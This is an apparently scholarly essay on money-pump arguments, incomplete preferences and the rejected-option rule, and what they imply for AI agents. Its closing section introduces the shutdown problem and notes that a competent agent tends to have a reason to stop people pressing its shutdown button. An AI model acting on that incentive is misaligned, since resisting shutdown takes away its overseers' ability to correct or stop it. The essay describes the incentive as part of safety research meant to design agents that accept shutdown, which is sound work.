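Language-model agents keep most of their record as text. Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the agent can take an earlier offer into account only if the text the model reads before each step contains some trace of it. When a long task produces more text than the model can read at once, the software around it commonly summarises or drops the older parts. A new session starts without the earlier text unless the software has saved notes and loads them again. An agent whose summary lists what it now holds, but not what it declined, is in the same position as the forgetful trader. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation in which the decision-maker is an organisation of many agents who have the same interests but act at different times. Such an organisation can have imperfect recall even if none of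 its members forgets anything. Similarly, if an AI agent runs several sessions at once, a trader could get the egg from one session and sell it back to another for a dollar, unless the sessions share a record.

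## Whether it is rational to let rejected options count

Gustafsson's objection to the rejected-option rule is that an agent may remember giving up an option and still have no reason to care. How much this matters depends on what one claims for the rule. The strong claim is that rationality requires agents to follow it, so an agent that gives up A and then takes A− chooses irrationally at the second step. The weak claim is that rationality permits agents to follow it. Defeating Gustafsson's argument for Completeness requires the strong claim, because his argument needs only the premise that taking A− at that point is not irrational. The weak claim is enough for someone who only wants to know how AI agents will behave.

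### The egg as a sunk cost

A sunk cost is a loss that nothing you do now can recover, and the usual advice is to ignore it. If you have paid for a film and hate it, you should leave, because staying won't get your money back. Gustafsson reasons the same way about the egg. By the time the agent chooses between B and A−, its earlier chance of having A is a sunk cost, and under Decision-Tree Separability its choice should depend only on its attitude to B and A−.

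The comparison with the film isn't exact. Someone who stays to the end does something they would rather not do, which is why the sunk-cost fallacy is harmful. An agent that takes the album because it once gave up the egg isn't acting against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to the album. Even if it is honouring a sunk cost, it does itself no harm by its own preferences. That doesn't answer Gustafsson, who objects that the lost egg gives the agent no reason to refuse A−, not that refusing is harmful. But it does mean that familiar examples of the sunk-cost fallacy support his principle less than they seem to.

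One possible reason comes from forward induction. Game theorists use it to interpret other players by assuming that their past moves were rational and inferring what they must be planning. An agent could apply this to itself. Giving up the egg could only have been rational if the agent meant to take the album, so it should now take the album. Gustafsson replies that assuming past rationality is useful in a game because it helps predict what someone will do next. At the last node there is nothing left to predict, and he sees no reason why the agent should then care whether its earlier choice was rational.

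The economist Mark Machina described a case in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just choose one. Abigail wins the toss. The mother now prefers to give her the treat, which seems reasonable even though this preference depends on a toss that is over and an outcome that is no longer possible.

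Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but explains her preference by the outcomes she would bring about. She cares about fairness, and Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The egg seems to be different, because A− is the same egg with the same dollar missing, whether or not the agent once had the egg for free. So a defender of the rule would do better to say that the agent's attitude to A− hasn't changed, and that the agent uses its history only to settle a choice its preferences leave open, than to say that the agent likes A− less because of how it got there.

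### Which choice to regret

Suppose the agent gives up the egg and then buys it back for a dollar. It has clearly gone wrong, and Gustafsson finds the mistake by asking which choice it should regret. It should regret the first, because it could have kept the egg without paying, which it prefers to having the egg and being a dollar poorer. In the second choice it turned down the album, which it doesn't prefer to that outcome.

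He uses the same point against Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who suggested that agents can avoid money pumps by never paying for something if they would regret having turned it down for free. That regret would be about the first choice. An agent at the second node knows that it won't regret the choice it makes there, so the prospect of regret gives it no reason to refuse A−.

In 2016, Gustafsson had argued instead that taking A− isn't irrational in itself but makes it irrational to have given up the egg, and that giving up the egg would have been fine if the agent had then taken the album. On this view, an agent that follows the rejected-option rule makes no mistake in the Single-Souring Money Pump, because it always takes the album after giving up the egg. The derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, the principle that agents should keep the egg at the start, would also fail.

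Gustafsson gave up this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on things the agent hasn't done yet. Under his later principle, Future-Choice Independence, what an agent should do now can depend on its beliefs about its later choices, but not on what those choices will actually be.

The principle does two jobs in the derivation. Take an agent that gives up the egg, takes the album and loses nothing:

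1. Imagine that this agent takes A− instead. Choosing differently now doesn't change the past, so it would have the same beliefs and preferences up to that point. By Future-Choice Independence, they would be no less rational than they actually are.
2. In the imagined case, the agent makes an irrational pair of choices. This is the Irrationality of Single Sourings, a principle that Gustafsson credits to the philosopher John Broome.
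3. By the Principle of Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two choices is irrational.
4. Decision-Tree Separability implies that it isn't the second, so it must be the first.
5. Future-Choice Independence now carries the verdict back to the actual case. The agent was irrational to give up the egg, although it never took A−.

This has an odd result in the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that declines all four offers keeps its egg for free and never chooses something it likes less than another available option. By Gustafsson's reasoning, it was still irrational to decline the first offer. He blames the agent's preferential gaps, but one could just as well doubt his principles, since the agent they count as irrational has lost nothing. A commenter on Thornley's essay objected that the agent is taking precautions against a later choice that it controls and could simply make well.

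The derivation also needs Rational Decomposition, the principle that every irrational sequence of choices contains an irrational choice. In Rabinowicz's counterexample, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. On the ranking B ≻ A ≻ A−, its only mistake was buying back the egg. On the ranking A ≻ A− ≻ B, its only mistake was swapping the egg for the album. The counterexample is troubling because the agent can be certain that it went wrong without being able to identify a step that was definitely wrong. It may matter whether such an agent has a preferential gap. In the 2016 paper, Gustafsson distinguished incomplete preferences from preferences that are complete but indeterminate, using the example of someone torn between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer.

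The rejected-option rule doesn't depend on this example. If rationality requires the rule, then taking A− is irrational, and Rational Decomposition can still be true.

### A puzzle about two holidays

Philosophers have argued about Separability in other settings, and Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a puzzle by Brian Hedden to classify their answers. (A different Bradley proposed Strong Maximality.) In the puzzle, you can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari, and adding $50 of spending money to either wouldn't change that. One box holds the safari tickets and another the scuba tickets. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose which box to take.

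Suppose you put the money in with the safari. On Tuesday you can have the safari and $50, or just scuba, and you have no preference between them. But if you take the scuba tickets, you end up with less than if you had put the money in with them. This is the Dual-Souring Money Pump again, and the soured options are the two holidays without the money.

Each of these claims is plausible, but they can't all be true:

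- Preferences can be incomplete.
- You may choose an option if you prefer nothing else on the menu to it.
- You may not take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Hedden seems to reject the last claim, and Adam Elga and Martin Peterson reject incomplete preferences. Bradley rejects the claim about what you may choose, as does anyone who thinks that rationality requires the rejected-option rule. Gustafsson has an unusual view of that claim. He thinks that when you have a gap between two options, choosing either is neither rationally permitted nor irrational. But the puzzle comes back if we replace "you may choose" with "it is not irrational to choose".

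Elga objects to planning, as Bradley reports it, because two people with the same preferences and options would face different rational requirements. If someone offers you scuba or the safari with $50, you can take either. If you put the money in the safari box yourself and planned to take that box, you have to take the safari. The rule likewise lets a newcomer take A− but forbids it to an agent that gave up the egg. Anyone who makes the strong claim for the rule has to accept this difference.

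How bad that is depends on why one believes in Separability. One reason is Hedden's time-slice rationality, on which all requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a single time, and what is rational for you depends on your current state of mind. Bradley thinks this obviously implies Separability, but it is less obvious for an agent with a memory. If you remember giving up the egg, that memory is part of your current state of mind, and the newcomer doesn't have it. Because your mental states differ, the time-slice view allows different requirements for each of you.

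The time-slice view also contradicts another of Gustafsson's premises, the Irrationality of Single Sourings. If rationality makes no demands on sequences, then giving up A and later taking A− can't be an irrational sequence. Gustafsson doesn't hold the time-slice view, since he accepts that there may be requirements that cover a stretch of time. He claims only that whenever you violate one, you also violate some requirement at a particular moment.

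An opponent of the rejected-option rule needs the narrower claim that only your current preferences determine what you may choose. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson support a claim like this by asking what it could mean to choose against your preferences to carry out an earlier plan. But the rule never requires that, as long as your strict preferences are transitive and you know your offers in advance. When your preferences leave two options open, something other than a preference has to settle the choice, and if a coin toss can do it, it is hard to see why a memory can't. This supports only the weak claim that you may follow the rule, not that you must, since nobody thinks it is irrational to ignore a coin toss.

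Peterson has another objection to planning. You might put the money in the safari box without knowing that you would choose again on Tuesday, and so have no plan to keep to. Peterson thinks it would still be irrational to take the scuba box. Bradley doesn't rely on this objection, because it isn't clear how coherent we should expect people to be about choices they couldn't foresee. The rejected-option rule can still handle the case if an agent counts options that it only later learns it could have had. By Tuesday you know that you could have had scuba with $50, which is better than scuba without it, so the rule excludes the scuba box.

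Other philosophers reach the same result by letting Monday's choice change your preferences. Sarah Moss proposes that you identify with one of the complete rankings that fit your preferences, and choose what is best on that ranking. On a view that Robert Williams discusses, putting the money in the safari box removes the rankings on which this wasn't the best thing to do, so by Tuesday you prefer the safari with $50. Bradley thinks Ruth Chang's "hybrid voluntarism" could be read similarly, and he builds his own solution on a suggestion of hers. On the first two views, you take the money because you now prefer to, whereas under Thornley's rule you take it while the preferential gap remains.

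### Keeping to a plan

Resolute agents also let the past count, by sticking to plans they have made. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps.

| Approach | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to. | It is irrational to choose against your own preference at the moment of choice. |
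| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan. | If the agent needs new preferences to escape, the old ones still seem irrational. |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to leave the plan. | People who have made a plan can still depart from it. |
| Second-Order | It keeps its ordinary preferences and adds a preference for being steadfast. | Everything the agent cares about already belongs in its ordinary preferences. |
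| Fine-Grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | It is irrational to care about this for its own sake. |
| Conservative | It follows the plan as long as it doesn't prefer to leave it. | Where the agent has no preference, leaving the plan isn't irrational. |

The Revision and Constraint Approaches also change the problem. If an agent can alter its preferences or restrict its later choices at the start, the decision tree should include that as an extra option. The trader could then attach a cost to the option high enough that the agent would refuse it and face the original pump.

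The Conservative Approach comes from Rabinowicz and is the closest of the six to the rejected-option rule. It doesn't help the job candidate with cyclic preferences, who plans to keep post P and then finds at the last node that R is better. But Gustafsson grants that, if rationality required this approach, it would block the derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution and so the money pump for Completeness. If rationality only permits the approach, it doesn't conflict with Separability, and the money pump still works. Gustafsson finds it unclear which Rabinowicz intended. Rabinowicz stresses that it is rational to *expect* yourself to keep to your plan later.

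The Conservative Approach and Thornley's rejected-option rule don't always agree. Suppose an agent in the Precaution Money Pump plans to take the album at node 3 but declines it when it gets there, and ends up with the egg. This breaks the Conservative Approach, because the agent left its plan without preferring to. The rejected-option rule allows it, because the agent likes the egg no less than anything it turned down. Conversely, an agent that foolishly plans to give up the egg and buy it back will do so on the Conservative Approach, because at the second node it doesn't prefer the album to A−. The rejected-option rule would stop it there. So the Conservative Approach protects only agents that start with a good plan, while the rejected-option rule also protects agents with a bad plan or none, once they have given something up.

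Gustafsson argues against the Conservative Approach as a requirement by considering the last node of the Precaution Money Pump, where the agent chooses between A and B−. Suppose it planned at the start to decline everything and keep the egg. It didn't prefer that plan to the one that ends in B−, and presumably passed over the B− plan only because the album was available for a dollar less. The album is no longer available at that price, so that reason no longer applies. Gustafsson admits that taking B− would make the agent's earlier refusal of the cheaper album look irrational, but he thinks this is "not something that affects your rationality at node 4". He also cites Broome to support the related point that merely having adopted a plan is no reason to keep to it.

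His reasoning applies even more directly to the rejected-option rule, which excludes B− because the agent turned down B. Thornley can reply with the proof that, under three assumptions, the rule never conflicts with a strict preference. The objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach, which is the main objection to resolute choice in general, therefore doesn't apply to the rule. To avoid paying, the job candidate has to keep P while wanting R, whereas the agent with the egg and the album only has to pick one of two things it doesn't rank, which it would have had to do anyway.

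That is a good reason for an agent to adopt the rule, and to think that following it isn't irrational. But it doesn't show that breaking the rule once is irrational, and Gustafsson's argument is stronger here. The agent adopted the rule to avoid ending up with less than it could have had. At the last node, the option that made B− a bad choice is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer any remaining option to B−.

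A defender of the rule can answer that the agent itself removed the better option. If the album had burned in a fire, the agent would not be at fault for taking a slightly worse one. But it refused the album knowing what would come next. It is natural to judge agents by everything they do in a situation they control, and by that standard ending with B− is a failure even if the last step seems fine on its own. Gustafsson agrees that such an agent has acted irrationally but disagrees about where the fault lies. His answer implies that agents who give up the egg and never lose any money are irrational, while the rule's defenders have to accept that two agents with the same preferences and the same menu can be subject to different requirements. Neither drawback seems decisive, but an argument for Completeness has to persuade people who don't already accept it, and they have no strong reason to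 prefer the drawback of Gustafsson's view to that of the rule.

### One choice or a policy for choosing

A similar problem arises for agents who can't give exact probabilities. Suppose an agent can say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 90%. Someone offers it a bet that pays $12 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet that costs $10 if it rains and pays $12 if it doesn't. The expected value of each bet runs from −$7.80 to $9.80, depending on which probability in the range we use. The agent therefore has a gap between taking either bet and doing nothing, so it may refuse the first and then, for the same reason, the second. But taking both would have guaranteed it $2 whatever the weather.

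The rejected-option rule prevents this if turning down the first bet counts as turning down everything the agent could have reached by taking it. That includes the pair of bets, which is better than having neither, so the rule forbids refusing the second bet when it is offered. Elga's complaint applies here as well. The rule forbids a person who has just refused the first bet from refusing the second, but allows someone with the same opinions about the weather to refuse it if they heard only about the second.

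*Choosing how to choose*, a paper on imprecise probabilities, offers a way to make sense of letting rejected options count. It evaluates strategies for picking among unranked options, as well as the options themselves. Under certain assumptions about which decisions the agent expects to face, it proves that the agent should not pick at random. It concludes that the agent should coordinate its choices among unranked options. The reasons for coordinating count against a strategy without counting against any single option the strategy might pick.

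The result is about which decision problem an agent might face, not about a series of offers, so it applies to the trader only by analogy. But the analogy fits this dispute well. A− is unobjectionable as one of two options at the second node, but a policy that sometimes gives up A and then sometimes takes A− is flawed, and an agent choosing a policy has every reason to choose a different one. Gustafsson can accept this, since his claim is about the node and not the policy.

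In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz takes a position between the two camps. He grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because it applies to actions one at a time. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that you are irrational. A person could therefore think it wise to keep track of rejected options without thinking that an agent which ignores them is irrational.

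Elsewhere, Rabinowicz treats arguments from exploitation as conditional advice. Making decisions as a unit can be burdensome and inconvenient for an agent, especially when the opportunities are spread out over time. An agent that wants to be able to decide piecemeal had better satisfy the constraints that these arguments support, but this doesn't show that rationality requires them. For Completeness, this would mean that agents that decide each offer separately are safer without preferential gaps, while agents that consider what they have rejected can safely have them. Isaac Levi goes further and denies that arguments based on choices at different times have any force.

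Thornley's rule does better on this reading than on Gustafsson's, but it is also a weaker objection to Gustafsson's argument. It shows that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid the pumps if it is willing to coordinate its choices over time. Gustafsson can accept this, because he denies only that such an agent would be rational throughout.

### What a forecast about AI agents needs

An AI agent could follow the rejected-option rule whether or not rationality requires it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because they would otherwise be open to exploitation. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but that we can learn something about how to model such systems from the way it fails. The rule is one way an agent might avoid exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

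Even an agent that accepted Decision-Tree Separability could behave as the rule requires. Separability implies that, after giving up the egg, the agent may take either the album or A− without being irrational. It doesn't require the agent to choose between them at random, so the agent can take the album every time. Gustafsson might still call the agent irrational for giving up the egg in the first place, but it would not lose a dollar to a trader.

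Evidence that agents escape money pumps won't settle whether they have gaps in their preferences. Gustafsson mentions experimental work which found that people don't let anyone pump them continuously, and this doesn't worry him. He remarks that someone who escapes by revising their preferences seems to have learned the lesson of the money-pump arguments. He may be right, but someone can also escape by remembering what they turned down, without revising their preferences. Gustafsson's claim is about which preferences are rational, so he can say that both kinds of people started with irrational ones. A forecaster needs to tell them apart, because only those who revised their preferences have lost their gaps.

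Developers also have some influence over how their systems avoid money pumps. A developer who wants an agent with preferential gaps can consider whole sequences of offers when designing or training it, and can favour agents that never end up with A− after giving up A. The developer doesn't have to convince anyone that such an agent is rational in Gustafsson's sense. But an agent trained only on isolated choices, with no earlier offers to remember, would have no occasion to learn that A− is acceptable if it hasn't given up A and a mistake if it has.

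## Whether the rule turns incomplete preferences into complete ones

An agent that gives up the egg and follows DSM will take the album over A− every time, although it has a preferential gap between them. On the behavioural definition, reliably choosing the album over A− is preferring it. If every avoided loss adds a preference like this, an agent that meets enough traders might end up with no gaps left. Petersen coined the word "trammelling" for the worry that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent finds acceptable, until it acts as if it ranked options that it doesn't rank.

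Wentworth worries that the Caprice Rule completes the agent's preferences "lazily", just as some computer programs work out a value only when it is needed. He thinks the agent gains another preference each time it has to choose between options it hasn't ranked. If so, the rule defends incomplete preferences only by gradually completing them.

### A committee that signs a contract

*Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have their own utility function and can veto any trade. This is close to the dominant approach, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes as representing incomplete preferences with sets of utility functions and valuing uncertain options at their expected value.

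Wentworth and Lorell's committee consists of John and David, who have to share a pizza. The table shows how much utility each gets from each topping.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

They receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee has a gap between anchovy and each of these. Mushroom corresponds to the egg, pepperoni to the egg with an extra dollar, and anchovy to the album. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

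Before the offers start, John and David could sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The committee then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This might be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of swap comes up more often than the other, so the contract uses random numbers, drawn once at signing, to decide whether each of them really gives up his veto.

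Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate the probabilities for the pizzas, but we can if we assume that the pair start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. An offer of the topping they already have changes nothing. The table shows how many times out of 125 they end up with each pizza.

| Topping | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives way | Both give way | Balanced contract |
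|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

John and David get anchovy too often if only John gives way and not often enough if both do. In the balanced contract, John always gives way and David does so with probability 7/9, which brings the expected number of anchovy cases back to 28 − 9 × 7/9 = 21 out of 125. The only change from the original is that six of the 125 cases move from mushroom to pepperoni, so each gains 6/125 of a unit of utility on average.

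Wentworth and Lorell claim that this trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and each of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete, and the preferences over the egg and the album are an example. They also show that a utility function can represent any preferences without this pattern, because the remaining gaps behave like ties. In the pizza case, when David keeps his veto with probability 2/9, the only gap left is between anchovy and pepperoni, and giving these two the same utility fits every trade the committee makes.

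An agent with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore always gain by committing itself in advance or modifying itself. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

### Is the contract an improvement?

The contract never turns a mushroom pizza directly into a pepperoni one. Across the possible sequences of three offers, it sometimes gives the pair anchovy where they would have had mushroom, and sometimes pepperoni where they would have had anchovy. As a committee, they can't rank the two toppings in either case, so only the overall probabilities are clearly better.

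*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two principles that conflict in cases like this. It defends Stochastic Dominance, which requires you to prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of getting outcomes you prefer. On this principle, the committee should prefer the contract. The other principle, Statewise Maximality, permits you not to disprefer a gamble if it is guaranteed not to give you an outcome you disprefer, so it allows the committee to keep its vetoes. Petersen's results about chance also favour the contract, because they rest on evaluating plans by their expected value on every utility function.

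Some commenters doubted that agents could always find such a contract. One described a case in which the two trades come up at average rates of 1 and 3, and the contract allows them with probabilities 1 and 1/3. If each trade comes up exactly once, the committee has a two-thirds chance of missing the improvement. Wentworth replied that the argument needs only some contract that improves on the original preferences, not the best one.

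Another commenter imagined that John is in prison and David is dead. Swapping John's life for David's and then swapping back, with John now free, would be an improvement, but nobody can make the second swap. Wentworth accepted that the argument needs both trades to have some chance of happening. Otherwise, the agent is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them alone.

### Thornley's objections

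Thornley argues that the contract fixes a fault in the veto rule, not in the preferences. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule never keeps a mushroom pizza if it knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, so there is no mushroom outcome for a contract to change.

This only works if the agent sees the second swap coming. But an agent that doesn't see it coming also doesn't know that it has missed anything, so the missed gain won't prompt it to change its preferences. Thornley compares such an agent to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

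In the remaining case, a far-sighted designer, or a training process, chooses the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell say their setup fits this case. Thornley accepts that such a designer might complete the agent's preferences, but points out that coherence arguments were supposed to show that capable agents would correct themselves. A designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences can also leave them incomplete.

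Thornley also doubts that the designer always gains by completing the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations, each with probability 0.5. In the first, it can keep A, or swap it for B and then choose between B and A+. In the second, it can keep B, or swap it for A and then choose between A and B+. If the agent picks A over B with probability p, it passes up a better version of what it has with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. So the designer gains nothing by making the agent always pick A or always pick B. If the first situation has probability 0.6 instead, always picking B reduces the chance of passing up a better version to 0.4, but it also changes how often the agent ends up with a version of A rather than a version of B, which may not be an improvement.

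It does help, though, if the designer makes the agent always take the sweetened item at the second step. Suppose p is 1/2 and the agent would otherwise toss a coin at that step. In Thornley's equal-probability case, it would then get A and B with probability 3/8 each, and A+ and B+ with probability 1/8 each. With this commitment, all four probabilities become 1/4. The agent gets as many eggs and albums as before, but more of them come with a dollar. It now behaves as if it were indifferent between the egg and the album, because an extra dollar always decides its choice. Thornley's example therefore doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's claim about short-sighted agents with far-sighted designers.

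Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples of agents that plan ahead, the agent doesn't mind whether it keeps or fills the gaps in its preferences. Thornley agreed that this was a problem he hadn't solved, but added that the Caprice Rule would complete an agent's preferences only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

### One ranking drawn at the start

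A commenter on Thornley's essay about coherence theorems suggested a way to picture an agent that takes its history into account. Before the game starts, the agent rolls a die to pick one utility function, then plays the whole game by that function. Thornley thought this sounded right.

When the agent knows all its offers for certain, it acts in any single play as if its preferences were complete. Suppose its preferences are transitive and DSM leads it to some outcome W. Then it does not prefer any other available outcome to W, so there is always a complete ranking that keeps all of its preferences and puts W above every other available outcome. An onlooker who sees the agent play once can use that ranking to explain everything it does.

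When chance is involved, DSM can permit a plan that doesn't maximize any utility function the agent might have drawn. One example is the earlier plan in which the trader's coin decides whether the agent keeps the album or buys back the egg for a dollar. This plan scores 7 on both the egg function and the album function, so it scores 7 on any weighted average of them. With weight w on the egg function and 1 − w on the album function, keeping the egg scores 5 + 5w and always taking the album scores 10 − 5w. For every w, at least one of these scores is 7.5 or more.

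The exception fails if the agent can toss a coin, because it then has a better plan. More generally, if an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomise freely among its plans, every plan that DSM permits maximises the expected value of some weighted average of those functions. So the agent's behaviour in any single decision tree will look like that of an expected-utility maximiser.

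### What was permitted and what the agent picked

Petersen accepts that an onlooker can often predict the agent's choices this way once it has started choosing, but denies that this is trammelling. In a section of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, he relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes. If you are indifferent between two cups of tea, you may take either, so taking the left one doesn't show that your preferences required it.

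Petersen and Chen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the direction arbitrarily, and both options were open to it when it chose.

The same goes for the agent that reliably takes the album over A−. A− was never an acceptable place to end up, because the agent could have kept A. The acceptable outcomes at the start were the egg and the album, and the agent could pick either. It has fewer outcomes left after giving up the egg, but only because it has moved through the tree. (Seamus Bradley's solution to the puzzle about the two holidays also suggests that the link between preferences and what is rationally permitted is less simple than people assume.)

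Later decisions don't change this if the agent expects them, because its plan already covers them. Petersen's argument for this case is conceptual, and he says that readers should judge it as such. He gives proofs for agents that discover parts of the decision tree they hadn't thought of.

### When the tree grows

Suppose an agent trades the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers to swap them back for free. This offer extends the decision tree but adds no outcome the agent hadn't already considered. Petersen proves that in such cases, if there are no chance events, the agent's choice stays as arbitrary as it was. Both the egg and the album were acceptable at the start and still are, so the agent may keep the album or take the egg back.

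If the trader asks for a dollar with the album, A− is a new option. Global-DSM, the version of DSM for unforeseen options, requires the agent to keep the album. Petersen counts this as trammelling because the agent had a gap first between A and B and later between A− and B, but had to take B the second time.

His bound on how far this can go assumes that preferences are transitive, that there are no chance events, and that comparability is transitive too: if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The options then fall into separate classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no options from different classes. Petersen proves that there are always at least as many options among which choice stays arbitrary as there are classes. The proof is short:

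1. Take X, an option that is at least as good as everything else in its class.
2. Global-DSM could exclude X only if something the agent can still reach, or something in the combined tree, made X unacceptable.
3. That would take an option the agent prefers to X, or one that it ranks equal to X but below something else. Either way, by transitivity, the agent would prefer some option to X.
4. An option preferred to X would be comparable with X, so it would be in the same class. But X is at least as good as everything there.

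Petersen illustrates this with options that are pairs (s, c). The agent can compare two pairs only if they have the same s, and then it prefers the one with the larger c. If the options are (1, 4), (1, 7), (2, 5), (3, 2) and (3, 6), the best for each s are (1, 7), (2, 5) and (3, 6). The agent can always choose freely among whichever of these three are available.

The other two options have no such protection. If the agent has passed up (1, 7) and must choose between (1, 4) and (2, 5), it has to take (2, 5), even though it has a gap between them, because only (1, 4) is worse than an option it passed up. If it has passed up both (1, 7) and (3, 6) and must choose between (1, 4) and (3, 2), it may take either, since both are worse than an option it passed up.

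The theorem sets a minimum number of options that stay open, which can be small. However many dollars a trader adds to or takes from the egg and the album, there are only two classes, so the theorem guarantees only that the best egg and the best album stay open. By Petersen's corollary, if n of the class-best options are available, the agent's choice is arbitrary between at least n options. When the agent has to choose between B and A−, only one of them is the best in its class, so the corollary doesn't guarantee the agent any freedom.

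The assumption about comparability also excludes many ordinary gaps. The person in Thornley's ice cream example can compare pistachio with mint-and-raisin, and mint-and-raisin with plain mint, but not pistachio with plain mint. The bound therefore covers the global gaps that Thornley wants AI agents to have, but not local gaps like this one.

Another of Petersen's results assumes only that preferences are transitive and that there are no chance events. If the agent can't compare any of the options it now faces with each other, and prefers no other option to any of them, its choice among them stays arbitrary. Petersen didn't work out what happens when the decision tree grows and also contains chance events, although he suspected that the main conclusions would hold.

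### What behaviour reveals

Wentworth replied that Petersen had only moved the completion to the start. He argued that if an agent's preferences became complete over time, we would call that trammelling even if nobody could tell in advance which complete preferences it would end up with. He thinks an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it does the same thing all at once. He doesn't see why it matters, for predicting or controlling an agent, whether its preferences required an action or merely permitted it.

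He later traced part of the disagreement to two meanings of "preference". DSM takes a set of preferences as input, but the preferences an observer infers from the agent's behavior, its revealed preferences, may differ from these. In a follow-up post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth says the key question is whether the revealed preferences are immune to trammelling, and that he is still unsure whether Petersen's proposal solves the problem. He also explains that by "no preference" he means the agent won't trade either option for the other, whereas the agents in Petersen's proofs may choose either one.

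Petersen answered that a few choices reveal very little. An agent that picks B from the menu {A, A+, B} might pick A+ from the same menu next time, so we can't conclude that it prefers B. Another commenter asked for a case in which no agent with complete preferences would behave the same way, and Petersen offered two menus:

- From {A+, A, B}, the agent sometimes picks A+ and sometimes B, but never A.
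- From {A+, B, B+}, it sometimes picks A+ and sometimes B+, but never B.

A complete ranking fits the choices from the first menu only if it ranks A+ and B equally at the top. It fits the choices from the second only if it ranks A+ and B+ equally, and both above B. No ranking can place A+ both level with B and above it, but the incomplete preferences correctly predict the choices from both menus.

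This rules out any single ranking, but not an agent that draws a ranking at random. An agent that draws a new ranking for each menu, sometimes favouring eggs and sometimes albums, produces exactly the pattern Petersen describes. Drawing only once would not produce this pattern, because an agent that drew "albums first" would always take B from the first menu and B+ from the second.

Another of Petersen's examples shows which of these DSM resembles when the agent knows what is coming. The agent picks one item from {A, B+} and then one from {A+, B}, and keeps both. It cares about each item separately, so having A and B is worse than having A+ and B+. DSM therefore permits three pairs:

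| First pick | Second pick | A ranking that explains both picks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | eggs above albums |
| B+ | A+ | more money above less |
| B+ | B | albums above eggs |

Petersen uses the example to show that we can't replace the gap between A and B+ with indifference. If we did, A and A+ would both be better than B, and we would wrongly predict that the agent never picks B+ and then B. He is right that no single ranking permits all three pairs. But each pair on its own fits some complete ranking, which is what Wentworth expected. An agent that first takes A must then take A+ over B, although it has a gap between them.

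The answer depends on how much of its future the agent plans as one decision. If it faces many separate decisions that it doesn't connect, its choices will keep revealing the gaps in its preferences, and Petersen's menus are the way to detect them. If it plans its whole life as a single decision tree, an observer of that life may see only choices that fit a complete ranking, though another agent with the same preferences could reveal a different ranking. Petersen's results show that the agent's preferences don't force it towards any particular ranking, but not that its behaviour, once it has a plan, will look different from that of an agent with complete preferences.

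Thornley takes a position between the two. In a comment on Wentworth's follow-up post, he accepts that agents which avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan act as if they had completed their preferences in those pumps. But he isn't sure that this "as if" preference has the other features we expect of a preference, such as a willingness to pay for the preferred option. DSM does sometimes produce this willingness to pay. Suppose the agent can keep the egg (A) or hand it to the trader. If it hands the egg over, it must then choose between getting it back less a dollar (A−) and paying a cent for the album. Only A− is unacceptable from the start, so DSM requires an agent that hands over the egg to pay the cent. If a newcomer faced the same choice without ever having had the egg, DSM would allow either option.

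## What this means for AI agents designed to accept shutdown

Thornley studies preferential gaps because of the shutdown problem, the challenge of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal by staying on, so a competent agent tends to have a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

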